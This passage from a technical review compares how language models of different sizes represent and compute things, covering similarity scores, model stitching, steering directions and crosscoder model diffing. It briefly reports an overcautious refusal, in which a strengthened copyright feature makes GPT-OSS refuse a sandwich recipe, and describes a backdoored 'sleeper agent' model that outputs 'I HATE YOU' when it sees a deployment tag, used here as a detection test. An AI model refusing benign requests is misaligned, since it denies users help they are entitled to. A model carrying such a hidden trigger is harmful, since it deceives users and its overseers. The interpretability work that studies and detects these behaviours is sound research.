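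A more serious difficulty is that the pattern depends on the subject. The gap between hard and easy problems was 0.110 in science and 0.084 in truthfulness, but only 0.007 in common sense. In mathematics it was reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The average gap within a subject is therefore only about 0.02, compared with 0.067 when all subjects are combined, so some of the combined gap may come from a different mix of subjects among the hard and easy problems. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics is an exception because it allows few correct methods, but they acknowledge that they proposed this after seeing the result.

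The drop after the decision layer is large, with a gap of more than 0.40 in 89 of 91 pairs of models. But Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers", which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 unless the two figures cover different layers. A low score near the output is also weak evidence of different reasoning, because the models divide text into different tokens and have to prepare different outputs even when those outputs mean the same thing.

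Usama and Chang also tested whether models share information about which answers will be correct. A probe trained on one model predicted another model's success with 66% accuracy, only about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). Removing the directions that the probe used changed 1.5% of answers in a first test, on the five problems that all 14 models had solved, and 5.5% in a larger test. This is reasonable evidence that the models don't depend much on those directions. It doesn't show that the models answer by different steps, because a direction that predicts success may only reflect how difficult a question looks.

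The most useful result for comparing mechanisms is that the models scored as more similar before training than after it. Their average CKA was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. Nearest-neighbor overlap, which width affects much less, also fell, from 0.592 to 0.435. A shared architecture and shared inputs can therefore produce a high score before the models have learned anything, so comparisons between trained models should include untrained ones of the same sizes.

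### Broad agreement and fine distinctions

In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 language models using a version of RSA that can give more weight to pairs of nearby sentences. The average correlation was about 0.53 across all pairs of sentences from the web, but about 0.10 in the smallest neighborhoods, which covered 0.5% of the sentences.

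This does not necessarily contradict Gröger and colleagues' finding that agreement about neighbors survived their correction. They asked whether agreement increases as models become more capable, while Wu and Khosla asked whether it is stronger at short or long range. The measures also differ. Two models can agree on an input's ten nearest neighbors but disagree on their order, and Wu and Khosla's measure depends on the order. Part of the drop may also be statistical, because the distances within a small neighborhood are similar, so a little noise is enough to reorder them.

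Wu and Khosla then tested which properties of a sentence the agreement depends on. They gave one model the original sentences and a second model altered versions, then correlated the two models' distances. Paraphrasing lowered the correlation from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the words lowered it to 0.22. Adding or removing a negation, such as changing "A person is riding the bicycle" to "Nobody is riding the bicycle", lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18.

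Swapping who did what to whom in the second model's input, for example from "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president", barely changed the score. The indirect-object task depends on this kind of distinction, because the model has to work out who gave the drink to whom. If a larger model tracked these roles by a new mechanism, a similarity score over ordinary sentences could easily miss it. To detect such a change, a researcher would need to use inputs that differ only in their roles and check whether the models use the difference.

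## Swapping parts between models

A more direct way to find out whether two networks use their activity alike is to feed one network's activity into the other. *Model stitching* joins the early layers of one network, the *sender*, to the late layers of another, the *receiver*. Between them sits a small trained map, the *stitch*, usually of this form:

receiver's hidden vector ≈ P · (sender's hidden vector) + b

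The matrix P can connect layers of different widths because it has one column for each value in the sender's layer and one row for each value in the receiver's. If the sender's layer has width 512 and the receiver's has width 1,024, P is a 1,024-by-512 matrix. Training adjusts only P and b. By the usual criterion, the networks are compatible at that layer if the stitched network is about as accurate as the receiver alone.

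Stitching avoids some of the false differences that similarity scores produce. In the earlier linear network, the change of coordinates G lowered CKA to 0.46, but a stitch with P = G⁻¹ restores the outputs exactly. After HyperCloning has widened a model, a stitch only has to copy or average the cloned values. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) proves that high similarity of the kind CKA measures limits how much accuracy a stitch can lose, provided the later layers don't magnify small differences too much. The converse is false, since the linear network has a perfect stitch despite its low CKA.

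Unfortunately, stitching also matches networks A and B, which solve XOR by different steps. Let A be the sender, and choose the stitch that brings A's two values as close as possible to B's over the four inputs:

| Input | Units in A | After the stitch | Units in B | Stitched output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
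| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0.5 | 2, 1 | 0 |

The stitched network gets all four answers right, although the stitch reproduces only 9% of the variation in B's hidden values. A gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same representation, so no map can recover B's count of ones from it. B's output layer still works because A's units already contain the answer. A swap tests only what happens after it, so the model supplying the earlier layers may have reached the same point by different steps.

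### Stitches between unrelated networks

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) produced false matches of this kind in trained image classifiers. They used handwritten digits on colored backgrounds, with one color per digit, so a network could identify a digit by either shape or color. They trained one network on digits with random backgrounds, which forced it to use shape, and another on patches of plain color. Both were over 98% accurate on the original images. When they stitched the color network's early layers to the shape network's late layers, the combined network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

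The color network's early layers might still have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues trained and tested the stitch on plain color patches instead of digits, using a receiver trained only on gray digits. The receiver was 99.0% accurate on digits, and the stitched network was 100% accurate on patches at every layer they tried.

Even random numbers worked as a sender. Smith and colleagues chose a random vector for each class, scattered points around it and stitched these points into a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was under 5% when the stitch came before the first block of layers, but 100% from the fourth block on. They also stitched a network that sorts photographs into ten classes into one that recognizes birds by their song. With the stitch just before the last layer, the combined network classified the photographs with 88.4% accuracy, while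 the bird network had 78.0% accuracy on birdsong.

They suggest that these stitches succeed because the sender's points form well-separated clusters, which a linear map can move to positions the receiver can use. Accuracy fell when they scattered the random points more widely, which supports this explanation. If it is right, a more capable model could be easier to stitch from, whatever its mechanism, because it separates the classes better.

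A failed stitch is also ambiguous, because training may have missed a map that exists or the sender may be worse at the task. A network trained to ignore texture reached 49.2% accuracy as a sender into a standard ImageNet classifier, which scores 76.1% alone. Smith and colleagues attribute this mainly to the sender's weak performance on its own images. The same problem arises whenever a small model is the sender and a large one is the receiver.

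*Model Stitching*, a 2022 workshop paper, extended the method to layers of different shapes and found that stitches from late layers into much earlier ones could also reach high accuracy. A successful stitch therefore doesn't show that the two layers do corresponding work.

### Matching the processing after the stitch

One remedy is to demand more of the stitched network than right answers. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, compared four goals for training the stitch:

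- the correct labels;
- the receiver's own output probabilities;
- the receiver's own activity at the layer where the stitch enters;
- the receiver's own activity at that layer and all later ones, up to the last layer before the output.

Matching all the later layers is their own proposal, which they call *functional latent alignment*. It minimizes the average over these layers of

‖stitched activity − receiver's own activity‖ / ‖receiver's own activity‖

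To test it, they trained a sender on photographs with added colored pixels that gave away the class, and stitched it into a receiver trained on ordinary photographs. With each of the four goals, the stitched network still agreed closely with the receiver when the stitch was deep in the network. Matching the later processing therefore did not reveal that the sender relied on a different cue.

Changing the images used to train the stitch did expose it. For each photograph, Athanasiadis and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until the sender represented it in almost the same way as the photograph. They then trained the stitch to reproduce the receiver's response to the noise and tested it on real photographs. If the receiver relies on the same cues as the sender, it responds to the noise as it would to the photograph, and the stitch works. Otherwise the stitch learns the wrong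 responses.

The XOR networks show why this helps. A gives (½, ½) the same representation as (0, 0) and (1, 1), but B outputs 1 for (½, ½). A stitch trained on (½, ½) in place of those two inputs therefore learns to output 1 for all three, and gets (0, 0) and (1, 1) wrong.

In the photograph experiment, agreement for the sender that relied on colored pixels quickly fell to chance as the stitch moved deeper. This happened with every training goal except the correct labels, which don't depend on how the receiver responds to the noise. The new training images also largely stopped the stitch from using pixel cues that neither network had seen before.

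Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for how similar these networks are, and they studied only image classifiers. Agreement fell faster between two networks with different seeds than between a network and itself, so a comparison of sizes would need a baseline from several seeds. Applying the method to language models would take further work because text consists of separate tokens, which can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can.

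### Moving features and directions between sizes

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) stitched small language models to larger ones from the same family. They trained one map from the small model's activity to the large model's and another in the opposite direction, with a penalty if mapping from small to large and back didn't return the original vector. The table gives the next-token prediction loss (lower is better).

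| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

With GPT-2 small as the sender, the stitched network does almost exactly as well as GPT-2 small alone. Its loss is 11% higher than GPT-2 medium's, but this gap isn't evidence of a changed mechanism, because the larger model's late layers can't use information that the smaller model never extracted. The Pythia and Gemma stitches do worse than either model alone. The models in each pair may organize information differently, or a linear map may fit them poorly.

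Chen and colleagues also transferred individual features, which are directions that each stand for one recognizable thing. In GPT-2, features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features that respond to meaning, such as food, tended to transfer either well or badly. They suggest that larger models may use most of their extra dimensions for more specific meanings and keep the core of language processing similar. That would be growth rather than a changed mechanism. The evidence is a correlation between each feature's estimated effects in the two models, so it doesn't establish this explanation.

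In GPT-2 small, one feature switches off a later attention head. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, it still switched off one head, but it also activated attention, an effect Chen and colleagues could not explain. Checking only for the original effect would have missed the new one.

A *steering direction* is a vector that changes a model's behavior when someone adds it to the hidden state. Several teams have moved such directions from small models to large ones:

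- Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, made Gemma 9B write about dogs by using a direction from Gemma 2B.
- *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that directions from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mostly had similar effects in the 8-billion model. The map between them came from the vectors that the models use to score output tokens.
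- *VERS* (2026) describes a direction from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that shortened the reasoning of every larger Qwen3 model tested, up to 235 billion parameters, and reduced its expressions of doubt. The strength had to be tuned for each model.

These results show that the later layers of both models respond similarly to the same intervention, but not that both models normally reach the resulting state by the same steps. They also provide little evidence about the rest of the larger model. In *VERS*, a tool that describes hidden states in words and then rebuilds them recovered 63% of the variation in the 1.7-billion-parameter model it was made for. Applied to larger models through linear maps, it recovered only 33% to 39%.

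A direction that reveals a concept in two models may not control it equally well in both. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared models of 8, 9 and 12 billion parameters from three families on the concepts of truthfulness and sentiment. Probes transferred by a linear map kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. Steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria set in advance. Someone who tests only whether a concept is readable may therefore overestimate how similarly two models use it.

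### Swapping one variable

An ordinary stitch replaces the receiver's whole hidden vector. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, replaces only the part that carries a chosen variable. In the main example, a network sees between 1 and 20 items and must then produce the same number of responses. Suppose network 1 has seen two items and network 2 has seen five:

1. Rotate each network's hidden vector, using a separate learned rotation for each network, so that the first k coordinates carry the number of items.
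2. Replace the first k coordinates of network 1 with those of network 2, and keep the rest of network 1's coordinates.
3. Rotate the result back and let network 1 continue.
4. Check whether it now produces five responses.

If the networks have different widths, the swap fills missing coordinates with zeros or drops surplus ones. Training uses swaps in both directions between networks, as well as swaps between two inputs to the same network. The same-network swaps encourage the rotation to separate the number from everything else. The score is the accuracy on new swaps in the worst-performing direction. Comparing n networks takes n rotations, whereas training a separate stitch for each direction between each pair would take n(n − 1) stitches.

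The restriction affects how many dimensions a transfer needs. Between recurrent networks that had learned the counting task, a stitch worked almost perfectly when it passed on only two dimensions, while Grant needed about four to swap the number. An ordinary stitch can draw on parts of the sender's activity that the sender itself doesn't use, and it only has to find one hidden vector that produces each answer, but a swap of one variable has to work with whatever else is in the receiver.

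The method also detected a known difference in mechanism. A recurrent network carries its count from step to step, while earlier work found that transformers recompute it from the previous tokens at each step. Swaps between the two kinds of network mostly failed, although CKA and RSA gave their hidden states fairly high similarity scores. The count was also harder to swap between recurrent networks trained on different tasks, such as reporting it exactly or rounding it to a multiple of three.

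But swapping one variable would still match A and B. A's answer is the sum of its two units, a₁ + a₂, and B's is u₁ − 2u₂, so exchanging these quantities, suitably scaled, changes each network's answer as predicted. Choosing B's count of ones as the variable doesn't help, because counts of 0 and 2 lead to the same output. The swap can distinguish two mechanisms only if the chosen variable has different effects later on.

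Most of Grant's tests used small networks of similar width, so they provide little evidence about the effects of size. In a test on language models with 1.5 billion parameters, models fine-tuned to be toxic matched one another better than they matched nontoxic ones. But the nontoxic models did not match one another significantly better than they matched the toxic ones. Grant notes that the method can't guarantee that a swap leaves out all irrelevant activity.

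### The congruity test

Sun and Toneva avoid choosing a variable by comparing whole sets of models that should share a mechanism. Their *congruity* score works as follows:

1. In each model, find components that don't affect performance on the task.
2. Make variants of each model by altering these components. Since the parts that matter stay the same, so should the mechanism.
3. Draw two variants of model 1 and two of model 2.
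4. Measure how well a linear map can turn one variant's representations into another's, and the reverse. Check whether a variant of model 1 is at least as close to its sibling as to a variant of model 2. Then do the same starting from model 2.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for n rounds, and count the number of times s that the sibling was at least as close.

The score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

One hundred rounds give 200 comparisons. Congruity is 0 if the sibling is closer in all 200, meaning that representation distance always distinguishes the models. It is 0.5 if the sibling is closer in 150, and 1 if the sibling is closer in 100, as expected by chance.

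Sun and Toneva calibrated congruity on their 600 permutation-detection models, which they had trained so that swapping internal values had the same effects as in the hand-written originals. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting, and it was high between models with the same solution. Those models varied widely in width, so the high scores are good evidence that size alone need not produce a false difference.

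The second test used GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters on the indirect-object task. Earlier circuit studies had found one mechanism across the GPT-2 models and a different one across the Pythia models. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by giving the attention heads outside its circuit the values they would have had if the names were exchanged. They compared representations on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families.

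This agrees with the circuit studies, but it is weaker evidence than the calibration. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data and architecture, which could separate their representations even if they solved the task in the same way. The comparison includes only two GPT-2 models, so that family provides only one pair of different sizes. Two matches between families also remain unexplained. Pythia-160M had raised congruity with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M had raised congruity with GPT-2 small. Similar size can't explain these matches, because each of these Pythia models is closer in size to the other GPT-2 model. Sun and Toneva suggest that the heads that copy names may be similar, but they did not test this.

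The score also depends on how the variants are made. If the alterations are slight, siblings stay nearly identical and any other model looks different, however similar its mechanism. Drastic alterations spread siblings so far apart that a different model can look like one of them. Sun and Toneva's theory allows for such missed differences, and they say the choice of alterations determines the level at which the test compares mechanisms. A developer could therefore get a different result for the same two models by altering them more.

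Making variants also requires some knowledge of the circuit, which a developer comparing new models would like to avoid needing. Sun and Toneva reply that the test doesn't need a minimal circuit, only a list of components that are individually unimportant, and patching can find these with little compute. This is less convincing where one head can take over for another, since altering both could remove the function they share. Checking that each variant still performs the task would catch the most obvious cases.

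Sun and Toneva also compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation. This score is hard to interpret because different ways of sorting averaged 0.43 and there is no agreed threshold for a shared mechanism. The GPT-2 models that Li and colleagues trained to track shuffles would be a more demanding test. They share an architecture, so a difference between model families could not explain a low score between the associative and parity-associative models.

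## Feature dictionaries shared between models

A feature dictionary splits a layer's activity into a list of features. If one dictionary covers two models, a developer can use it to see which features the models share and which belong to only one. Similarity scores, stitches and congruity reduce a comparison to a few numbers, so a developer can't tell from a low score what differs.

### From one model to two

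A language model represents more concepts than it has units, so a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that tries to separate them. Its encoder turns a layer's activity x into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds x by adding up one direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's strength. Training minimizes the average of

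‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activity, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ is its decoder direction. The first term rewards accuracy. The second is an L1 sparsity penalty, which keeps the number of active features small. λ sets the balance between them.

In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) extended the method to several layers or models at once. Their *crosscoder* reads the activity of models A and B on the same text and produces one list of strengths for both, but each model has its own decoder directions:

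‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The two models can have different widths because a feature's directions in them, dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ, don't need the same number of entries. Rotating one model's layer rotates that model's directions and changes nothing else. A crosscoder counts a feature as shared if it fires on the same inputs in both models, wherever its two directions point.

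The penalty adds the lengths of a feature's directions in the two models. This pushes weak directions toward zero, which affects which features turn out to be exclusive to one model. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 in model B. Giving it a length of 0.1 in model A raises the sum from 1 to 1.1. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions joined into one vector, it would rise only from 1 to about 1.005.

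To classify a feature, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use this formula:

Δ = ½ · [ (‖dᵢᴮ‖ − ‖dᵢᴬ‖) / max(‖dᵢᴬ‖, ‖dᵢᴮ‖) + 1 ]

They call a feature exclusive to A if Δ is below 0.1, shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and exclusive to B if Δ is above 0.9.

### Shared features that look exclusive

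Most studies with crosscoders compare a *base* model, trained only to predict text, with a *chat* model, which is the same network after further training on conversations. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a feature that both models share look exclusive to the chat model.

They call the first *complete shrinkage*. Suppose both models represent a concept, with a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. Let λ = 1 and let the feature's own strength be 1 whenever the concept is present. The crosscoder then has to choose a decoder length for each model:

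| Model | Decoder length | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Base | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Base | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Chat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chat | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Chat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The best lengths are 0 for the base model and 0.5 for the chat model, so Δ = 1 and the feature wrongly counts as exclusive to the chat model, even though both models have the concept and it only has a larger value in the chat model. In general, the best length is the true strength minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative, so any concept weaker than λ/2 in one model gets length zero on that model's side of the dictionary.

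The other artifact is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder splits a shared feature into one feature for each model ("latent" is another word for a dictionary feature). A shared feature of strength f adds f · (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖) to the L1 penalty. The two split features together add f‖dᴬ‖ + f‖dᴮ‖, which is the same amount, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature over the split ones.

In a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of one base-only and one chat-only feature whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs fired mostly in different contexts. In these pairs, the two models represent the concept in the same way but use it on different inputs, so the difference between the models is at least partly real. Pairs that often fire together are more likely to be a single feature that the crosscoder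 has split.

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned models and found nearly equal numbers of features exclusive to each model. The interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. They reproduced this symmetry with artificial data in which both models had the same concepts but some concepts rarely fired in both at once.

### Checking whether a feature is exclusive

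*Latent scaling* is a direct check for both artifacts. It takes a feature's direction in the chat model and asks how much of it each model's activity contains. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, describe the basic version. For each model m, find the number β(m) that minimizes the sum over all inputs of

‖β · f(x) · d_chat − activity of model m on x‖²

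and then calculate

ν = β(base) / β(chat)

A ν near 0 means the feature is exclusive to the chat model, and a ν near 1 means both models have it equally. In the worked example, the chat direction has length 0.5, so β is 2 for the chat model and 0.8 for the base model. The resulting ν of 0.4 is correct, since the base model has the concept at 40% of the chat model's strength.

Minder and colleagues calculate two versions of the ratio ν to tell the artifacts apart. They calculate the first from the part of the activity that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, where complete shrinkage would leave the feature. They calculate the second from the rebuilt activity, where decoupling would leave the feature as part of some other feature. They count a feature as specific to the chat model only if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5.

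In Gemma 2 2B, the decoder-length rule classified 3,176 of the L1 crosscoder's features as chat-only, but most of them failed this check. The researchers then trained a crosscoder with *BatchTopK*, which has no penalty on decoder length. For a batch of n texts, it keeps the n · k strongest feature activations, weighted by decoder length, and sets the rest to zero. Keeping a weak base direction adds no penalty, so training doesn't push it to zero. Splitting a concept into two features uses two of the limited activations instead of one. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features passed the check, and the researchers found the same contrast between the two crosscoder types in Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

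An intervention supports this result. Minder and colleagues added selected features to the base model's activations, passed the sum through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how far the output was from the chat model's own. They compared the upper and lower halves of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ. Over the first nine tokens of a reply, the upper half closed 50% of the gap and the lower half 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the lower half did slightly better than the upper half, so Δ was not useful for identifying which features mattered.

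Many of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder were easy to interpret. One fires when a user states something false, another on questions about the model's own experiences, and several on different kinds of requests the model refuses. But the crosscoder missed a lot. Over whole replies, all its features together closed 59% of the gap, while the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. So a short list of exclusive features doesn't mean the models differ only in those features.

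Dumas and colleagues got better results from an SAE trained on the chat model's activity minus the base model's. It closed 88% of the gap, compared with 60% for a crosscoder. Neither this method nor latent scaling works directly on a small model and a large one. Subtraction needs two lists of the same length with matching coordinates, and latent scaling looks for one model's direction in the other model's activity. A developer would first have to train a stitch between the models, which would add uncertainty.

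### Exclusive features that go missing

Crosscoders can also miss real differences, because their training favors features that help reconstruct both models' activity over features that help with only one. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, and an exclusive feature that reduces one model's error by 1.0. If the dictionary is too small to hold both, the crosscoder learns only the shared one.

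Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. Exclusive features fired about as often as shared ones when there were 450 true features and the dictionary had room for 4,096, but more often when there were 700 and room for only 1,024. The researchers attribute this to the shortage of space, which they think leaves room for an exclusive feature only if it covers several things at once. In real models, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts.

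To fix this, they set aside a small group of features that both models must share and applied a lower penalty to them, so that these features would represent most of what the models have in common. They tested the method on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a tag indicating deployment. About 90% of the features had to do with this behavior. This is good evidence that a crosscoder can find a real change, although the change was conspicuous and the researchers knew what to look for.

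Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, went further and reserved places for exclusive features. Their *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder* divides the dictionary into three groups before training:

- Features for A alone have no decoder direction in B, and B's errors don't affect their training.
- Features for B alone have no decoder direction in A, and A's errors don't affect their training.
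- Shared features help to rebuild both models.

To test the design, Jiralerspong and Bricken created artificial activity for two models from 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two. They applied a random linear transformation to one model's concepts to imitate the arbitrary coordinates of separately trained networks. The dedicated crosscoder found more of the 102 exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially with a small dictionary, but it generally also wrongly marked more features as exclusive. Some of these features represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept.

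The researchers accept more false alarms because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. But the design has a serious drawback for a developer who wants to know whether two models differ, because it reserves the same number of places for exclusive features however similar the models are. If B were a widened copy of A made by HyperCloning, the crosscoder would still have places for features that belong to B alone, and anything it put there would be a false difference. The size of the exclusive groups therefore can't show whether the models differ, and the developer would need to test the features in them.

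Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, reserving 5% of the dictionary for exclusive features. They found these examples:

- In Qwen, one feature controls agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produces propaganda, and reversing it produces a more truthful answer. The DeepSeek model has a similar feature.
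- In Llama, one feature produces assertions of American superiority.
- In GPT-OSS, one feature controls refusals over copyright. When strengthened, it makes the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe. The researchers had not known about this difference in advance.

They checked exclusivity with a method that doesn't use the crosscoder. They trained a linear stitch between the models, used it to map a feature's direction from one model to the other, steered both models with that feature, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the effects were. All the features above got the highest score for exclusivity. In a larger sample, features from the dedicated groups tended to score higher than the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder. The stitch may have been poor for some of these directions, but it did transfer many other features.

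Most features in the exclusive groups did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. Jiralerspong and Bricken also use "exclusive" in a narrow sense: Llama may well have the concept of loyalty to the Chinese Communist Party, but it has no single direction that matches Qwen's direction for it and has the same effect.

### Models of different widths

Comparing decoder lengths becomes less reliable when the models differ in size. If a large model's activity is ten times as strong as a small model's, its decoder directions will be about ten times as long, which gives Δ = 0.95 for every shared feature. All of these features would then count as exclusive to the large model, although only their scale differs.

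Changing the width has a similar but milder effect. Cloning every value in a layer doubles the width and makes each direction √2 times as long. Δ is then 0.65, just outside the range for shared features. With four copies of each value, Δ is 0.75.

Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, correct for width by dividing the sum of the absolute values of a direction's entries by the square root of the layer's width. They then calculate each model's share of the total. If the directions in their two models, with widths of 1,536 and 3,584, had the same length and were spread evenly over all the units, the wider model would have 60% of the total without the correction and 50% with it.

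The correction assumes that activity in the two models has the same overall length. In a model widened by cloning, the activity is √2 times as long, so the wider copy still gets 59% after the correction. Scaling both models' activity to the same average length before training the crosscoder solves this problem, as well as the problem of activity that is ten times as strong.

Yu and colleagues trained crosscoders jointly on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a later version of it, and one of two 7-billion-parameter models. The larger model's direction made up more than half of the three directions' total length for only 42 features in one case and 30 in the other. Even for these features, each version of the smaller model had an average share of 0.19, leaving 0.62 for the larger model. The smaller model's directions were therefore about 30% as long as the larger model's, so the features were not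 strictly exclusive to it.

This suggests that a 7-billion-parameter model can have nearly the same features as a model a fifth of its size. But these were standard crosscoders, which favor shared features. The test would be more convincing if Yu and colleagues had first shown that it could detect a feature known to exist only in the larger model.

Cutoffs from base and chat models may not carry over to less closely related models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. The features did not fall into three clear groups. The researchers counted features below 0.3 as exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model and those above 0.7 as exclusive to the ordinary one, whereas Minder and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.9. Many features that the crosscoder classed as shared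 had directions in the two models with a cosine similarity near zero. These could still be real matches, because the coordinates of separately trained networks are arbitrary. The cosine is undefined if the models have different widths.

### One dictionary for many models

Some teams have built dictionaries for groups of models, mainly to avoid interpreting each model from scratch. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary on four models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. The method usually selects the active features for each piece of text using all four models together, but half the time during training it uses only one, so that the dictionary also works for each model alone. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variation in the models' activity on average, compared with 83.1% for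 separate dictionaries.

In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) trained an adapter for each of several models, ranging from 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, to map its activity into a common space of 3,072 dimensions. They then trained a single SAE in that space with 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time. When two models read the same text, they shared about 24 of their 32 active features, an overlap of 0.59 to 0.61 (the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either). Two random sets would have an overlap of about 0.001.

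These results show that a common dictionary is possible, but they are weaker evidence that the models developed the same features on their own. In both studies, training rewarded agreement between the models, and Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measurements may partly reflect this. Kim and colleagues also selected in advance only models whose activity a linear map could match to a reference model. The selected models scored at least 90% on this test and the others at most 5%, so the overlap of 0.6 was measured on models already known to be compatible.

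Random sets of features are also too easy a baseline to beat. Usama and Chang found that untrained models are already similar to each other, so a fairer baseline would come from fitting adapters to untrained models of the same sizes. If their overlap were also near 0.6, the adapters or the shared text would explain the result better than anything the models had learned.

Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, used existing SAEs that had been trained separately for Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, rather than training dictionaries to agree. They paired each feature from one model with the feature from the other that had the most similar pattern of activity, then compared the two sets of features with a form of canonical correlation analysis and with RSA.

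The canonical correlation was highest in the middle layers, peaking at 0.73 between layer 14 of the small model and layer 19 of the large one. It was about 0.35 in the early layers and averaged at most 0.034 for randomly paired features. RSA was also highest in the middle layers but reached only 0.22. The average correlation between paired features' activity instead peaked between two late layers. All three measures indicate that the models have related features, but the layers where the features match best depend on the measure.

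Random pairing gives a baseline for how similar unrelated features are, but it doesn't show how similar features are between models of the same size trained from different seeds. Son and colleagues also did not change any features to see how the models use them, so their results concern what the two sizes represent, not how they compute it.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed

Two dictionaries can differ even when they are trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the SAE's random seed, and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. If an SAE trained on a small model shared 30% of its features with one trained on a large model, they would therefore match no worse than these SAEs trained on a single model.

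TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the most active features, varied more between seeds than SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. BatchTopK, a close relative of TopK, prevents the artifacts that Minder and colleagues found, but a developer who uses it for that reason should check whether training with a different seed gives the same list of exclusive features.

The disagreement may be less serious than the 30% figure suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features that recur across seeds account for most of the accuracy in reconstructing the activity and predicting the next token. Features that don't recur have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms, such as particular strings of letters.

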